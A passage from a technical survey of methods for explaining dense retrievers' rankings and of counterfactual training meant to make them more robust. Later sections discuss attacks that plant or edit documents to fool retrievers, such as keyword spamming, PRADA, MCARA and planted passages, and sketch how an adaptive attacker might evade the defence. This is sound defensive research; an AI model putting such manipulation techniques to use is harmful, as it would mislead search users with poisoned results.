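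But they don't always predict what happens when someone removes a word. Suppose the activation function turns negative numbers into zero, and one word adds 2 to its input while another adds −3. The total is −1, so the output is 0 and the line is flat. DecompX then gives both words a contribution of 0, even though removing the second word would raise the output to 2. The method also keeps the attention weights from the full text, although removing a word would change them.

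Fayyaz and colleagues applied DecompX to dense retrievers. They split both embeddings into parts, one for each token, and multiplied every query part by every document part:

$$q\cdot d=\sum_k\sum_l q_k\cdot d_l$$

The result is a heat map with one cell for each pair of words. In one map, the match between "Esteban" and "Estevao", two forms of the same explorer's name, adds little to the retriever's relevance score.

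On text classifiers, DecompX did better than earlier methods in standard tests of faithfulness. Those results may not apply to retrievers, whose scores depend on two texts. Fayyaz and colleagues used the maps only to find possible biases. They then used controlled pairs to confirm these biases on average, but didn't check the map of any particular document.

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) presents a method for models that encode two texts separately. It builds on integrated gradients, which correct a weakness of ordinary gradients. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at $x=2$ is 0, even though $x$ matters. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from an uninformative reference input to the real one. In this example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying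 it by the distance of 2 gives the correct value of 1.

For two texts, each cell of the explanation is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^{\top}J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j,\qquad\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=s(a,b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numerical inputs for the texts, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are reference inputs made of padding tokens. $J_a$ and $J_b$ hold the encoder's average gradients along the two paths. Adding up the cells that belong to the same two tokens gives a table of word pairs. In one example, two sentences about coffee have a similarity of 0.82, and the table links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

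The cells in that example add up to the score with an error of about 0.001, but the calculation starts from the ninth layer. By then each token's vector already carries information from its neighbours, so the cell for "coffee" also reflects the words around it. In the best-performing model, attributions to the earliest layers had not converged after 2,500 steps along the path. A model based on RoBERTa did better, with an average error of about 0.01 when the calculation started from the input.

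The tables are also hard to shorten. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the largest 5% of cells added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The sums vary so much because many cells are negative and cancel others. Möller and colleagues needed 78% of the cells to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. If the same share applied to a ten-word query and a 300-word passage, a reader would have to check 2,340 word pairs.

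The exact method also requires changing the model. The reference must have an embedding of zero, so Möller and colleagues subtracted its embedding from all the others, replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, and fine-tuned the model again. For their best model, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell slightly, from 0.876 to 0.859. But the explanation describes the altered model, and they tested the method on sentence similarity, not on search. Opitz and colleagues report that a later, approximate version works on unmodified models and correlates sufficiently with the exact one.

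### Imitating the ranking

An older approach explains a ranking with a simpler model that produces a similar ranking. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021) builds such a model from 20 axioms, which are rules that a sensible ranking should follow. Under one axiom, the document with more occurrences of the query's words should rank higher if the two documents have similar lengths. For each pair of documents, each axiom either ranks one above the other or gives no preference. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns to predict the neural model's order from these preferences.

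Völske and colleagues used axioms to explain the rankings of five neural and three classical models, using the top 1,000 results for 200 queries. The axioms explained the order well when two documents had very different scores, but much less well when the scores were close. The overall fit was about as limited for the classical models, whose formulas are fully known, as for the neural ones. A poor fit may therefore mean that the list of axioms is incomplete, and it is weak evidence that a neural model is unusual.

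*Explain like I am BM25* (2023) uses BM25 as the simpler model and adds words to the query until BM25's top ten results resemble the neural model's. In an invented example, adding "chest", "pain" and "cardiac" to the query "heart attack signs" makes BM25 return most of the neural model's results, so the neural model behaves as if the searcher had typed those words too.

The test measures how much the two top-ten lists overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared documents by the number of distinct documents across the two lists, so six shared documents give 6/14, or 0.43. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top.

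Even a perfect overlap wouldn't show how the neural model computed its ranking. With only ten documents to match, several sets of added words may work equally well, and they can't all be the reason for the ranking. The simpler model can also fail to imitate the neural model on documents unlike those used to fit it. Zhong and colleagues' planted passages misled Contriever but not BM25, so a version of BM25 could closely reproduce Contriever's ordinary results without predicting how Contriever responds to an attack.

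### Finding readable features in an embedding

Instead of imitating the output, a sparse autoencoder looks for readable directions in the embedding. It turns an embedding $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the embedding from the list. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

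The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding $\hat h$. The second penalises the total size of the active features, which pushes most features to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter explanation but a less accurate $\hat h$.

Park and colleagues used a variant that has no such penalty and keeps only the strongest features, about $k$ per text. They gave it 32 times as many features as the embedding has dimensions and trained it on the retriever SimLM's embeddings of MS MARCO's passages and training queries. A language model then wrote a description of each feature based on the passages that activated it most strongly. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the strongest feature had the description "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

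The table shows how much retrieval performance fell when the search used rebuilt embeddings. A reconstruction error of 1 would mean that the rebuilt embeddings were no more accurate than always guessing the average embedding. MRR@10 is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the relevant passage, counting 0 if the passage is outside the top ten.

| | Original embeddings | 32 features per text | 128 features per text |
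|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| MRR@10 on MS MARCO | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Relevant passages found in the top 1,000 | 98.6% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Odd passage correctly identified | | 85.9% | 76.4% |

The last row reports a test in which GPT-4.1 mini had to identify the one passage out of ten that didn't strongly activate a feature. Using more features reproduced the embedding more accurately, but each feature was less coherent.

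The rebuilt embeddings nearly always kept the relevant passage in the top 1,000, but they were less reliable about the order near the top. The reason is that the score has a part that the document's features don't cover:

$$q\cdot d=q\cdot\hat d+q\cdot(d-\hat d)$$

Suppose document A outscores document B by 0.01, but the leftover part of A's score, the last term, is 0.03 larger than B's. The features alone would put B ahead by 0.02, so no description of them could explain why A ranked first.

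People who saw a query, two passages and the feature descriptions were right 90.3% to 93.8% of the time when predicting which passage SimLM would rank higher. In two of the three kinds of pair, only one passage was in SimLM's top 1,000, which probably made the choice easier. The main results don't include people who saw the passages without the descriptions, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped. None of these tests removed individual features to see whether the score changed.

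In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) added a contrastive loss to the autoencoder's training, which kept search accuracy close to that of the original embeddings. By changing selected features of the autoencoder, they could steer the results, for example towards documents written from a particular perspective. Steering shows that a feature can affect rankings, but not whether it decided a particular one.

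### Making more of the document visible

*Xetrieval* argues that an autoencoder can miss what a document is for or what questions it answers, because these may be only implicit in the embedding. Cai and colleagues therefore had a language model write a summary of each training document, a statement of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. They encoded these texts with the retriever and trained three small networks to predict the new embeddings from the document's original embedding. To explain a ranking, the system then needs only these networks, not the language model.

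An autoencoder finds the features of the query, the original document embedding and the three predicted ones. The explanation lists the features that are active in the query and in at least one version of the document. In one example, the query was about Marx's account of profit, and the document was a passage on surplus value. An ordinary autoencoder found two vague connections, one of them described as "Detailed explanations of concepts". The connections *Xetrieval* found included "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

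That feature wasn't active in the original document embedding, only in the predicted ones. The retriever's score, however, comes from the original embedding. To test whether the features still matter to it, Cai and colleagues edited the original embedding $z_d$ in two ways:

$$z_d^{\setminus S}=z_d-\Pi_S(z_d-b),\qquad z_d^{S}=b+\Pi_S(z_d-b)$$

$S$ is a set of features from the explanation, $\Pi_S$ projects a vector onto their directions, and $b$ is a constant vector that the autoencoder adds. The first edit erases these features, and the second keeps only these features. With the retriever e5-large, erasing them lowered the average similarity to the query on all seven datasets, and keeping only these features raised it. Both effects were larger than with the same number of features from an ordinary autoencoder. Features that were active in the document but absent from the explanation had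 the opposite effect.

Part of this result is expected because the method selects features that the query also activates, and the directions of those features tend to point towards the query. Suppose the query is at (1, 0) and the document at (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. Erasing the document's first coordinate lowers the cosine to 0, and keeping only that coordinate raises it to 1, whatever label the first axis has. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is more informative, because that method also selected features shared with the query but had less effect.

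The test also doesn't show whether the descriptions are accurate. To check whether "Surplus value and capitalist profit" is the right name, someone would have to remove that subject from the passage itself, encode the new text and compare the scores. Cai and colleagues checked the descriptions separately by having a language model use each one to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were more accurate with their descriptions than with those for the ordinary autoencoder.

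Adding the predicted embeddings' similarities to the original score also improved search, raising e5-large's average nDCG@10 from 61.5 to 64.2 out of 100. The combined score therefore ranks documents differently from the original one, so an explanation based on the predicted embeddings may describe a good reason to retrieve a document even if that reason had little influence on the retriever.

### Swapping parts between two runs

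Activation patching tests the parts of a network directly. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used it in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* to find where a retriever detects that a document repeats a query word. They studied TAS-B, a small model with six layers of 12 attention heads each. Each head separately weights the tokens it draws information from.

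For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two copies of a document. One ended with the extra word "snowfall" and the other with the filler word "a", which kept the lengths equal. They ran the model on the "snowfall" copy and saved its internal values. Then they ran it on the filler copy, replacing one internal value with the saved one, and measured

$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{snowfall}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

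If the filler copy scores 100, the "snowfall" copy 104 and the patched run 103, the impact is 0.75, meaning the replaced part accounts for three quarters of the increase.

Four of the 72 heads had a large impact. Patching them in more than reproduced the increase, and switching them off lowered performance significantly. Two are in the first two layers and mostly connect repeated occurrences of the same word. The other two are in later layers, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they combine this signal with the rest of the document. In the last two layers, the information moves to the start marker, whose vector becomes the embedding.

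From about 6,800 queries, Chen and colleagues chose the 100 whose scores changed most when they added a query word, which made a clear result more likely. The four heads mattered for the most relevant tenth of the documents and had almost no effect on the least relevant tenth. They found no important heads when they removed query words instead of adding them.

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, repeated the experiment with the same data and found the same four heads. But when they put the extra word at the start of the document, three of those heads had the lowest impact of all. No head stood out in Spanish or Chinese, perhaps because the model was trained on English text.

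Savolainen and colleagues also looked for where TAS-B registers a document's length. Adding one irrelevant word didn't consistently lower the score, so they doubled each document's length by repeating "guantanamo". Using patching, they traced the effect to the start marker in the later layers, but not to particular heads. They also point out that the impact formula assumes every edit moves the score in the expected direction. When some edits don't, positive and negative results mix and are hard to interpret.

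*MechIR* (2025), a software toolkit for such experiments, includes a test on 1,000 examples covering all levels of relevance. In the dense retriever tested, no single attention head responded strongly to added query words. The result of four heads in TAS-B may therefore be specific to that model or to the queries chosen.

Patching one part of a model also doesn't show how its effect reaches the score, because every later layer can pass the change on. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) uses path patching to trace the routes such effects take from input to output, but in rerankers rather than dense retrieval models.

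### Retrievers altered to be readable

Researchers can also change the retriever so that its scores are easier to interpret. The score from Park and colleagues' second retriever splits exactly into one part for each feature the query and passage share. For the query "when does the fall start", the features shared with the right passage included one about solstices and equinoxes, while BM25 ranked a passage about falling objects higher.

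This retriever had an MRR@10 of 0.343 on MS MARCO with the more coherent set of 32 features and 0.368 with 128 features. Both scores are well above BM25's 0.183 but below SimLM's 0.411. Park and colleagues also tested the 988 queries for which BM25 missed the right passage in its top 1,000. The version with 128 features scored 0.143 on these queries, and SimLM scored 0.185. A developer who needs an exact list of reasons can get one with a moderate loss of accuracy, though some of the labels remain vague.

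IMRNNs, a method from Saxena and colleagues, keep the original retriever and add two small networks. One uses the query to produce a matrix that adjusts every document's embedding, and the other uses the documents to adjust the query's embedding. The explanation consists of the words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the adjustment.

For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the words for the relevant document were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico", and those for an irrelevant page about weather channels were "Raining", "Innate" and "Sky". The adjustment lowered the relevant document's similarity from 0.94 to 0.87 and the irrelevant one's from 0.39 to 0.05, so the gap between them grew from 0.55 to 0.82. It also improved accuracy on MS MARCO, raising the nDCG of e5-large-v2 from 0.85 to 0.88.

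The main weakness is that the words describe only the adjustment. The relevant document already had a similarity of 0.94, which "Peso" doesn't explain. Saxena and colleagues judged the explanations by examining a few examples, and acknowledge that some words, such as "Innate", make no sense. They didn't test the effect of removing "Peso" from the document.

The choice of words may also be partly arbitrary. Saxena and colleagues compare the adjustment, a vector in the space of finished embeddings, with the encoder's table of token vectors. Rotating all the finished embeddings, and changing the added networks to match, would leave every score and the token table the same, but different words would be closest to the adjustment. Sensible words like "Peso" suggest that the two spaces are at least partly aligned in the models they tested, though the scoring doesn't guarantee this alignment.

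### Maps of a whole model

*ExpertLens* (Sokli, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a whole instead of explaining individual scores. The retrievers studied pass each embedding through six small networks, called experts, and a gate sets how much each expert contributes. The method projects the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map that separates documents where the gate's selection changes, and colours each document by its expert.

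Sokli and colleagues mapped a retriever without experts using a different method from the one they used for two retrievers with experts, so distances on the maps aren't comparable. In one example, the relevant document appears much closer to the query on the maps with experts, but the measured distances usually increased when experts were added. With the small model TinyBERT on NQ, adding experts and training the gate on labelled text raised the average cosine distance between queries and relevant documents from 0.239 to 0.309. The share of queries with a relevant document in first place still rose, from 12.9% to 14.8%, which is possible because a document's rank also depends on its competitors' distances. With BERT-Base on the 2019 edition of a public search evaluation, however, the share of relevant documents in the top 20 fell from 40.0% to 38.7% with experts.

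Sokli and colleagues also conclude that the experts specialise, and that those with fewer documents handle text with a richer vocabulary. On NQ, the ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.208 for an expert with an average of 732 of the top 1,000 documents, and 0.731 for an expert with 16. But this ratio falls as any collection grows, because words repeat, and for the whole of NQ it was 0.006. Random groups of 732 and 16 documents would show much the same pattern. Comparing groups of equal size would show whether any specialisation remains.

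### Does changing the named part change the score?

The table compares the methods by whether anyone has changed what an explanation names and checked the effect on a retriever's score.

| Method | What the explanation names | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | Pairs of words | Documents, to test the patterns seen in the maps | The features affected scores on average, but nobody tested individual maps |
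| Attribution by Möller and colleagues | Pairs of words | Nothing | The parts add up to the score of an altered model |
| Axioms and expanded BM25 queries | Rules or extra query words | Nothing | The stand-in partly reproduces the ranking |
| Autoencoder by Park and colleagues | Described features | The whole embedding, not single features | Search quality fell by 10% to 20% |
| *Xetrieval* | Described features | Groups of features in the embedding | The score moved as predicted on seven datasets |
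| Activation patching | Attention heads | Values inside the network | The score moved as predicted for words added at the end, in one model |
| IMRNNs | Words | Nothing | A few examples look sensible |
| *ExpertLens* | Experts and regions of a map | Nothing | The maps and profiles are descriptive |

The methods with direct causal evidence identify things that a searcher can't use, such as the tenth head in the first layer or a direction in the embedding. Methods that highlight words in the text are easier to use but have weaker evidence. Researchers could test these word-based methods by deleting or replacing the highlighted words in a few thousand documents, encoding the new texts, and comparing the changes in score with the predictions. Deleting random words of similar frequency would show how much of the change comes from damaging the text.

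### Could an explanation expose a manipulated document?

None of the experiments above tested whether an explanation method reveals that a document was planted or edited. The activation patching experiments come closest, because they add a query word to a document, which is a mild form of keyword stuffing. Chen and colleagues suggest using their method to study attacks in future work.

Explanations based on an autoencoder can't distinguish between two texts with the same embedding, because the autoencoder receives only the embedding. Li and colleagues' 2025 attack, for example, produces nonsense text with nearly the same embedding as a top-ranked document. An autoencoder would probably find many of the same features in the nonsense, and their descriptions would make it look like a good result. Li and colleagues attacked SimLM, the same retriever that Park and colleagues explained, so researchers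 could test this with existing models.

Other attacks might be easier to notice. Planted passages for Contriever have unusually long vectors, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text might reconstruct them badly. A large reconstruction error would then be a warning, although it wouldn't identify the words responsible.

Methods that assign scores to words could point to the jumbled tokens in a planted passage, but a reader would notice those anyway. Fluent edits are harder to detect. If an attacker has replaced 50 words with near-synonyms, a heat map of the scores may highlight the new words, but the reader doesn't know that the page once used different ones. Honest pages also get high relevance scores from a few words, such as the name of the library someone is looking for, and a heat map can't show why the author chose those words. Attackers may also be able to interfere with the explanation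 itself. Möller and colleagues warn that adversaries can make gradients misleading.

Researchers could test whether explanations help people spot edited documents by mixing those documents with untouched ones that rank equally high, then asking people to find the edited ones with and without the explanations. The test needs the untouched documents because a method that made every document look suspicious would otherwise seem to work perfectly.

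## Can one training method make a retriever both sturdier and easier to explain?

In *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, Chen and colleagues (not the team that studied TAS-B's attention heads) argue that dense retrievers are easy to manipulate and hard to explain for the same reason. They say these models respond too weakly to a document's key passage, the part that makes it relevant to the query, and too strongly to changes elsewhere. If they are right, one change to a retriever's training might fix both problems.

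### The sensitivity condition

Write $d_{p}$ for document $d$ after someone has changed passage $p$, and $p^+$ for the key passage. A retriever is sensitive in Chen and colleagues' sense if

$$|s(q,d)-s(q,d_{p^+})|\ \text{is large and}\ |s(q,d)-s(q,d_{p})|\ \text{is small for every other passage}\ p$$

They state the condition in words and set no thresholds.

Suppose a library's web page has one passage on its reading rooms, one on its Sunday hours and one on its maps. For a query about Sunday closing, removing the passage on hours should lower the retriever's score for the page a lot, and rewriting the passage on maps should hardly affect it. An attacker who could only rewrite the passage on maps would then gain little. Someone who wanted to know why the page ranked high could change one passage at a time and see which change affected the score.

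Recent retrievers often fail to rank a document above a copy that contradicts it. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) compares documents with copies in which one claim is reversed. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 ranked the original higher in 83% of pairs. A Qwen3 retriever and a Jina retriever did so in only about half, even when the edit changed up to a quarter of the text. BM25 doesn't process meaning, so its advantage must come from the changed words or the change in length.

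Even a retriever that met both halves would be open to some attacks. An attacker can insert a false key passage, such as invented Sunday hours. The page then addresses the query, so a sensitive retriever should raise the page's score. Dense retrievers are poorly equipped to notice the falsehood. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, 2025) tested 12 embedding models on a factuality benchmark. Their accuracy was typically 25% to 35%, compared with 60% to 70% for the language models they were built from.

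The condition also does not cover planted passages, because it compares two versions of one document. A jumbled GASLITE passage has no earlier version, so the condition does not limit its score.

The condition is also hard to meet for a model that stores one vector per document. If the score is a dot product, an edit changes it by $q\cdot(d'-d)$, where $q$ is the query vector and $d$ and $d'$ are the document vectors before and after the edit. Rewriting the passage on maps must therefore change the document vector in a direction perpendicular to the query about Sundays, but not to a query about maps. The model has to separate the effects of the passages this way for every question the page might answer.

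### Sharing the score among passages

To train for sensitivity, Chen and colleagues need to know which passage is the key one. The simplest test is to delete each passage in turn and see how far the score drops. This test can miss a passage if another one matches the query equally well. They use the Shapley value, which averages a passage's effect over all combinations of the other passages:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

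$N$ is the set of the document's $n$ passages, and $v(S)$ is the relevance score of a document that contains only the passages in $S$. If the passages are added to an empty page one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the passages in $S$ come before passage $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average gain in relevance score from adding passage $i$.

Take a document with passages A, B and C and these scores:

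| Passages kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Passage A comes first in a third of the orders and adds 0.50. It follows only B in a sixth of them and adds 0.30, follows only C in another sixth and adds 0.35, and comes last in a third and adds 0.25. Its share is therefore

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.50)+\tfrac16(0.30)+\tfrac16(0.35)+\tfrac13(0.25)\approx0.358$$

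| Passage | Drop in score when deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.358 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.183 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Unlike the three separate drops, the Shapley values add up to the full score. Deleting C raises the score, but its Shapley value is slightly positive because C scores 0.10 by itself. A is the key passage here by both methods.

The difference is larger in the earlier example with two sentences that match the query perfectly and one unrelated sentence. Deleting either matching sentence lowers the score by only 0.19, but each has a Shapley value of 0.51. The unrelated sentence has a Shapley value of −0.13.

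*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies four axioms to documents, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Two of them are that the shares must add up to the total and that an item that never changes the result must get zero. The axioms guarantee that a retriever's score is divided consistently, even if the score itself is unjustified.

The combinations also differ in length and passage position. Deleting a passage shortens the document, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers prefer short documents. Deletion also moves later passages forward. If a retriever processes only the first 512 tokens, deleting an early passage can bring in text that was cut off in the full document, and that text then gets a share of the score.

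### The cost of trying every combination

A document's $n$ passages form $2^n$ combinations, and the retriever has to encode each one. Three passages need 8 scores, ten need 1,024 and twenty need about a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 parts.

An average MS MARCO web document has 1,129 words, or about nine passages of 128 words. Encoding all 512 combinations of those passages is practical for one explanation. For the 164,190 examples that Chen and colleagues assembled, an exact calculation would take about 84 million encodings, and longer documents would require far more.

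The usual shortcut is to average over a sample of random orders. Halving the typical error of the estimate takes four times as many orders. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) instead fits a simple linear model to about ten trials per retrieved document, and reports that accuracy drops substantially with few trials. Chen and colleagues say they reduced the computation but don't say how many combinations they used. They acknowledge that applying the method to large collections needs more work.

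A developer can also do the computationally heavy part during training. *EnComp* (2026) presents a tool that shortens retrieved passages before a language model reads them. During training, the tool compares each passage with copies that lack one sentence, and learns to predict how much each removal reduces the chance of answering the question. In use, it reads each passage once, without altered copies.

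### How often the method finds the right passage

Chen and colleagues matched MS MARCO's web documents with its separate collection of labelled passages, which gave them the relevant passage for each query and document. They cut the documents into overlapping windows and ranked the windows by importance. They then measured the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled passage within its document.

| Method | DPR | ANCE | ColBERT |
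|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the document's rank after deletion | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.482 |
| Change in its score after deletion | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.625 |
| Shapley value | 0.625 | 0.638 | 0.647 |
| Score of the passage by itself | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.623 |
| Retriever trained on labelled passages | 0.703 | 0.725 | 0.733 |

The Shapley value beat single deletions by only 0.006 to 0.022. Scoring each passage as if it were a short document did almost as well and needs just one encoding per passage. The Shapley value did worse than single deletions for two older models that extend word matching, docT5query (0.561 versus 0.568) and deepCT (0.567 versus 0.575), although the results table marks both as significant improvements.

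These figures used windows of 128, which kept 95.8% of the labelled passages intact, compared with 51.8% for windows of 64. The Shapley figures also come from a version that averages each passage's value with its neighbours', because a calculation limited to non-overlapping windows skips half the passages.

The labels record which passage people found relevant, so this test measures how plausible an explanation is to people, not how faithful it is to the retriever's decision. A low score can mean that the method misidentified what the retriever relied on or that the retriever relied on the wrong passage.

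### Altered copies of a relevant document

Chen and colleagues then make three kinds of counterfactual document from each relevant document $d^+$ and train the retriever to rank them in a set order.

| Copy | Construction | Required place |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, $d'$ | Remove one random sentence from the key passage | Below the original, above the full copy |
| Full, $d^*$ | Remove the whole key passage | Below the partial copy, above irrelevant documents |
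| Adversarial, $d_{adv}$ | Replace 5% of the document's words at random and keep the version whose score rises most | Below the original, above the full copy |

The full copy ranks above irrelevant documents $d^-$ because it is still about the right subject. The complete order is

$$s(q,d^+)>s(q,d')>s(q,d^*)>s(q,d^-),\qquad s(q,d^+)>s(q,d_{adv})>s(q,d^*)$$

To enforce it, they use a loss for each pair of documents $x$ and $y$ in which $x$ should score higher:

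$$\ell(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,x)}}{e^{s(q,x)}+e^{s(q,y)}}=\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s(q,x)-s(q,y))}\bigr)$$

This is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when $x$ leads by 1 and 0.13 when it leads by 2. The new terms are

$$L_{neg}=\ell(d^+,d')+\ell(d',d^*),\qquad L_{adv}=\ell(d^+,d_{adv})+\ell(d_{adv},d^*)$$

$$L_{pos}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^*)}}{e^{s(q,d^*)}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

and the full loss adds them to the ordinary contrastive loss $L_{cla}$:

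$$L=L_{cla}+\alpha\,(L_{neg}+L_{adv})+\beta\,L_{pos}$$

$L_{neg}$ treats the full copy as a negative, and $L_{pos}$ treats it as a positive compared with unrelated documents. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two losses. One option is to set $\beta$ to the full copy's own relevance score and $\alpha$ to 1 minus that score. Another is to set $\beta$ to the key passage's normalised Shapley value. This seems backwards, because the more important the lost passage is, the more the document counts as a positive. A third option, adjusting the weights during training, worked best.

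These losses cover the first half of the sensitivity condition much better than the second, because none of them trains the retriever to keep its score steady when an unimportant passage changes. The closest is $L_{adv}$, which trains it to rank a document with scattered word changes above one that has lost its key passage. The altered copies also all come from relevant documents, but an attacker usually wants to promote an irrelevant one.

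Some of the required orderings are also doubtful. If the library page's key passage is "Hours change at weekends. On Sundays it is open from ten until four", removing the first sentence leaves the answer in place, but the loss still pushes that copy below the original. And if an unlabelled document among the negatives answers the query, $L_{pos}$ pushes it below a copy with no answer.

A retriever could lower $L_{neg}$ just by favouring longer versions, because the original is longer than the partial copy, which is longer than the full copy. Replacing the deleted passage with another one would make length a weaker cue. Chen and colleagues found that deletion worked better than substitution for finding key passages, but they report no such comparison for training.

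### What the training changed

The trained retrievers found the labelled passage slightly more often. The table gives the results with Shapley values and the best weighting.

| Retriever | Before training | After, with MS MARCO's passage labels | After, with GPT-3.5's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.629 |
| ANCE | 0.638 | 0.649 | 0.640 |

Chen and colleagues mark only the gains with MS MARCO's labels as significant, and those labels are the passage-level annotations the method is meant to make unnecessary. A DPR model trained on labelled passages in the usual way scored 0.703, so the new training closed about a seventh of the gap to that score.

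The paper's methods section also describes training on key passages chosen by Shapley value, which would need no passage labels. The results tables don't list this version. According to the abstract, the method can extract key passages without such labels. That is true of the Shapley calculation, which reached 0.625 on an ordinary DPR model before the new training.

Search quality stayed about the same. DPR's mean reciprocal rank for whole documents rose from 0.277 to 0.280 and ANCE's from 0.315 to 0.317, but neither change was significant. A method that improves robustness without harming search would still be useful.

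$L_{neg}$ and $L_{pos}$ improved DPR's score for finding the key passage only when used together. The score fell from 0.625 to 0.618 with $L_{neg}$ alone and to 0.609 with $L_{pos}$ alone, but rose to 0.635 with both. Adding $L_{adv}$ raised it only to 0.636.

### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the trained DPR against the attacks query-term spamming, PRADA, PAT and MCARA. They compared it with three defences: CertDR, PIAT and ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked documents to the training data. The table shows how far the mean reciprocal rank for whole documents fell, as a percentage of its value without an attack.

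| Attack | Adversarial training | CertDR | PIAT | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamming | 13.5% | 12.4% | 10.7% | **10.1%** |
| PRADA | 15.8% | 14.1% | 12.8% | **12.3%** |
| PAT | 16.9% | 14.7% | **12.5%** | 13.7% |
| MCARA | 19.2% | 17.3% | **14.8%** | 16.1% |

Counterfactual training beat adversarial training and CertDR against all four attacks, but its results against PIAT only partly support the abstract's claim that it surpasses the best existing defences. PIAT was significantly better against PAT and MCARA. Counterfactual training led by about half a percentage point against the other two attacks, a difference that isn't marked as significant. Its practical advantage over PIAT is that it doesn't need examples generated by a real attack.

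The table doesn't include an undefended DPR, so we can't tell how much damage any of these defences prevented. If an ordinary DPR had lost 17% under MCARA, counterfactual training would have achieved very little, but if it had lost 40%, the result would be impressive.

Chen and colleagues did include the original model in a separate test of finding key passages in attacked documents. Under MCARA, the original model's score fell by 10.4%, and the newly trained model's fell by 8.0%. Under spamming, the scores fell by 4.7% and 3.7%. The new training therefore made the explanations somewhat more stable, but most of the damage remained. $L_{adv}$ helped more here than on clean documents. Adding it alone reduced the fall under MCARA from 10.4% to 9.1%, while adding $L_{neg}$ and $L_{pos}$ together reduced it to 9.8%.

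A fall in search quality is also an indirect measure of an attack's success. Chen and colleagues don't report how many manipulated documents entered the top ten, which is what an attacker cares about and what Liu and colleagues measured when they introduced MCARA. They also don't say whether they reran each attack on the trained model or reused documents edited to fool an earlier one.

The researchers did not test an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knew about the training could put a false answer in a passage written to look like the key one, or use all 50 of MCARA's substitutions on a single passage. The researchers think the model may not withstand new and more sophisticated attacks.

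### Deletion and generated negatives

Chen and colleagues' losses closely follow earlier work. In *Evidentiality-aware Retrieval for Overcoming Abstractiveness in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed the evidence from a relevant passage and used the remainder as both a negative and a weak positive. When a dataset didn't mark the evidence, they deleted one piece of the passage at a time and chose the deletion that made a question-answering model least confident.

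In Song and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, the share of questions with the answer in the first result rose from 31.8% to 35.4%. The gain shrank to 2.0 points when training also included hard negatives from BM25, and to 1.3 points with negatives that an earlier version of the retriever had ranked high. Altered copies seem to help less when the other negatives are good. Song and colleagues also used short Wikipedia passages, where removing the evidence changes much more of the text than it does in a long web page. This may be why Chen and colleagues found no significant gain.

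Later researchers had language models write the altered documents, which allows more precise changes than deletion but gives the retriever a new shortcut. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed three generated negatives per query with 15 real ones. Search got worse on three of four datasets because the retriever learned to recognise generated text instead of judging relevance. When they trained only on negatives generated with a standard prompt, average nDCG@10 fell to 1.7 out of 100.

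Zhang and colleagues first have a language model list the requirements that a document must meet to answer the query, then write a version that breaks exactly one. It might describe an enzyme's structure when the query asks about its function, or events from 2017 when the query asks about 2019. Second, they add an extra loss that spreads the scores of generated negatives over the same range as those of real ones, so that the two can't be told apart by their scores. Average nDCG@10 rose to 66.6, from 64.7 with real negatives alone. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the better-written negatives improved results by 0.9 points without the extra loss and by 2.3 with it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the method against any attacks.

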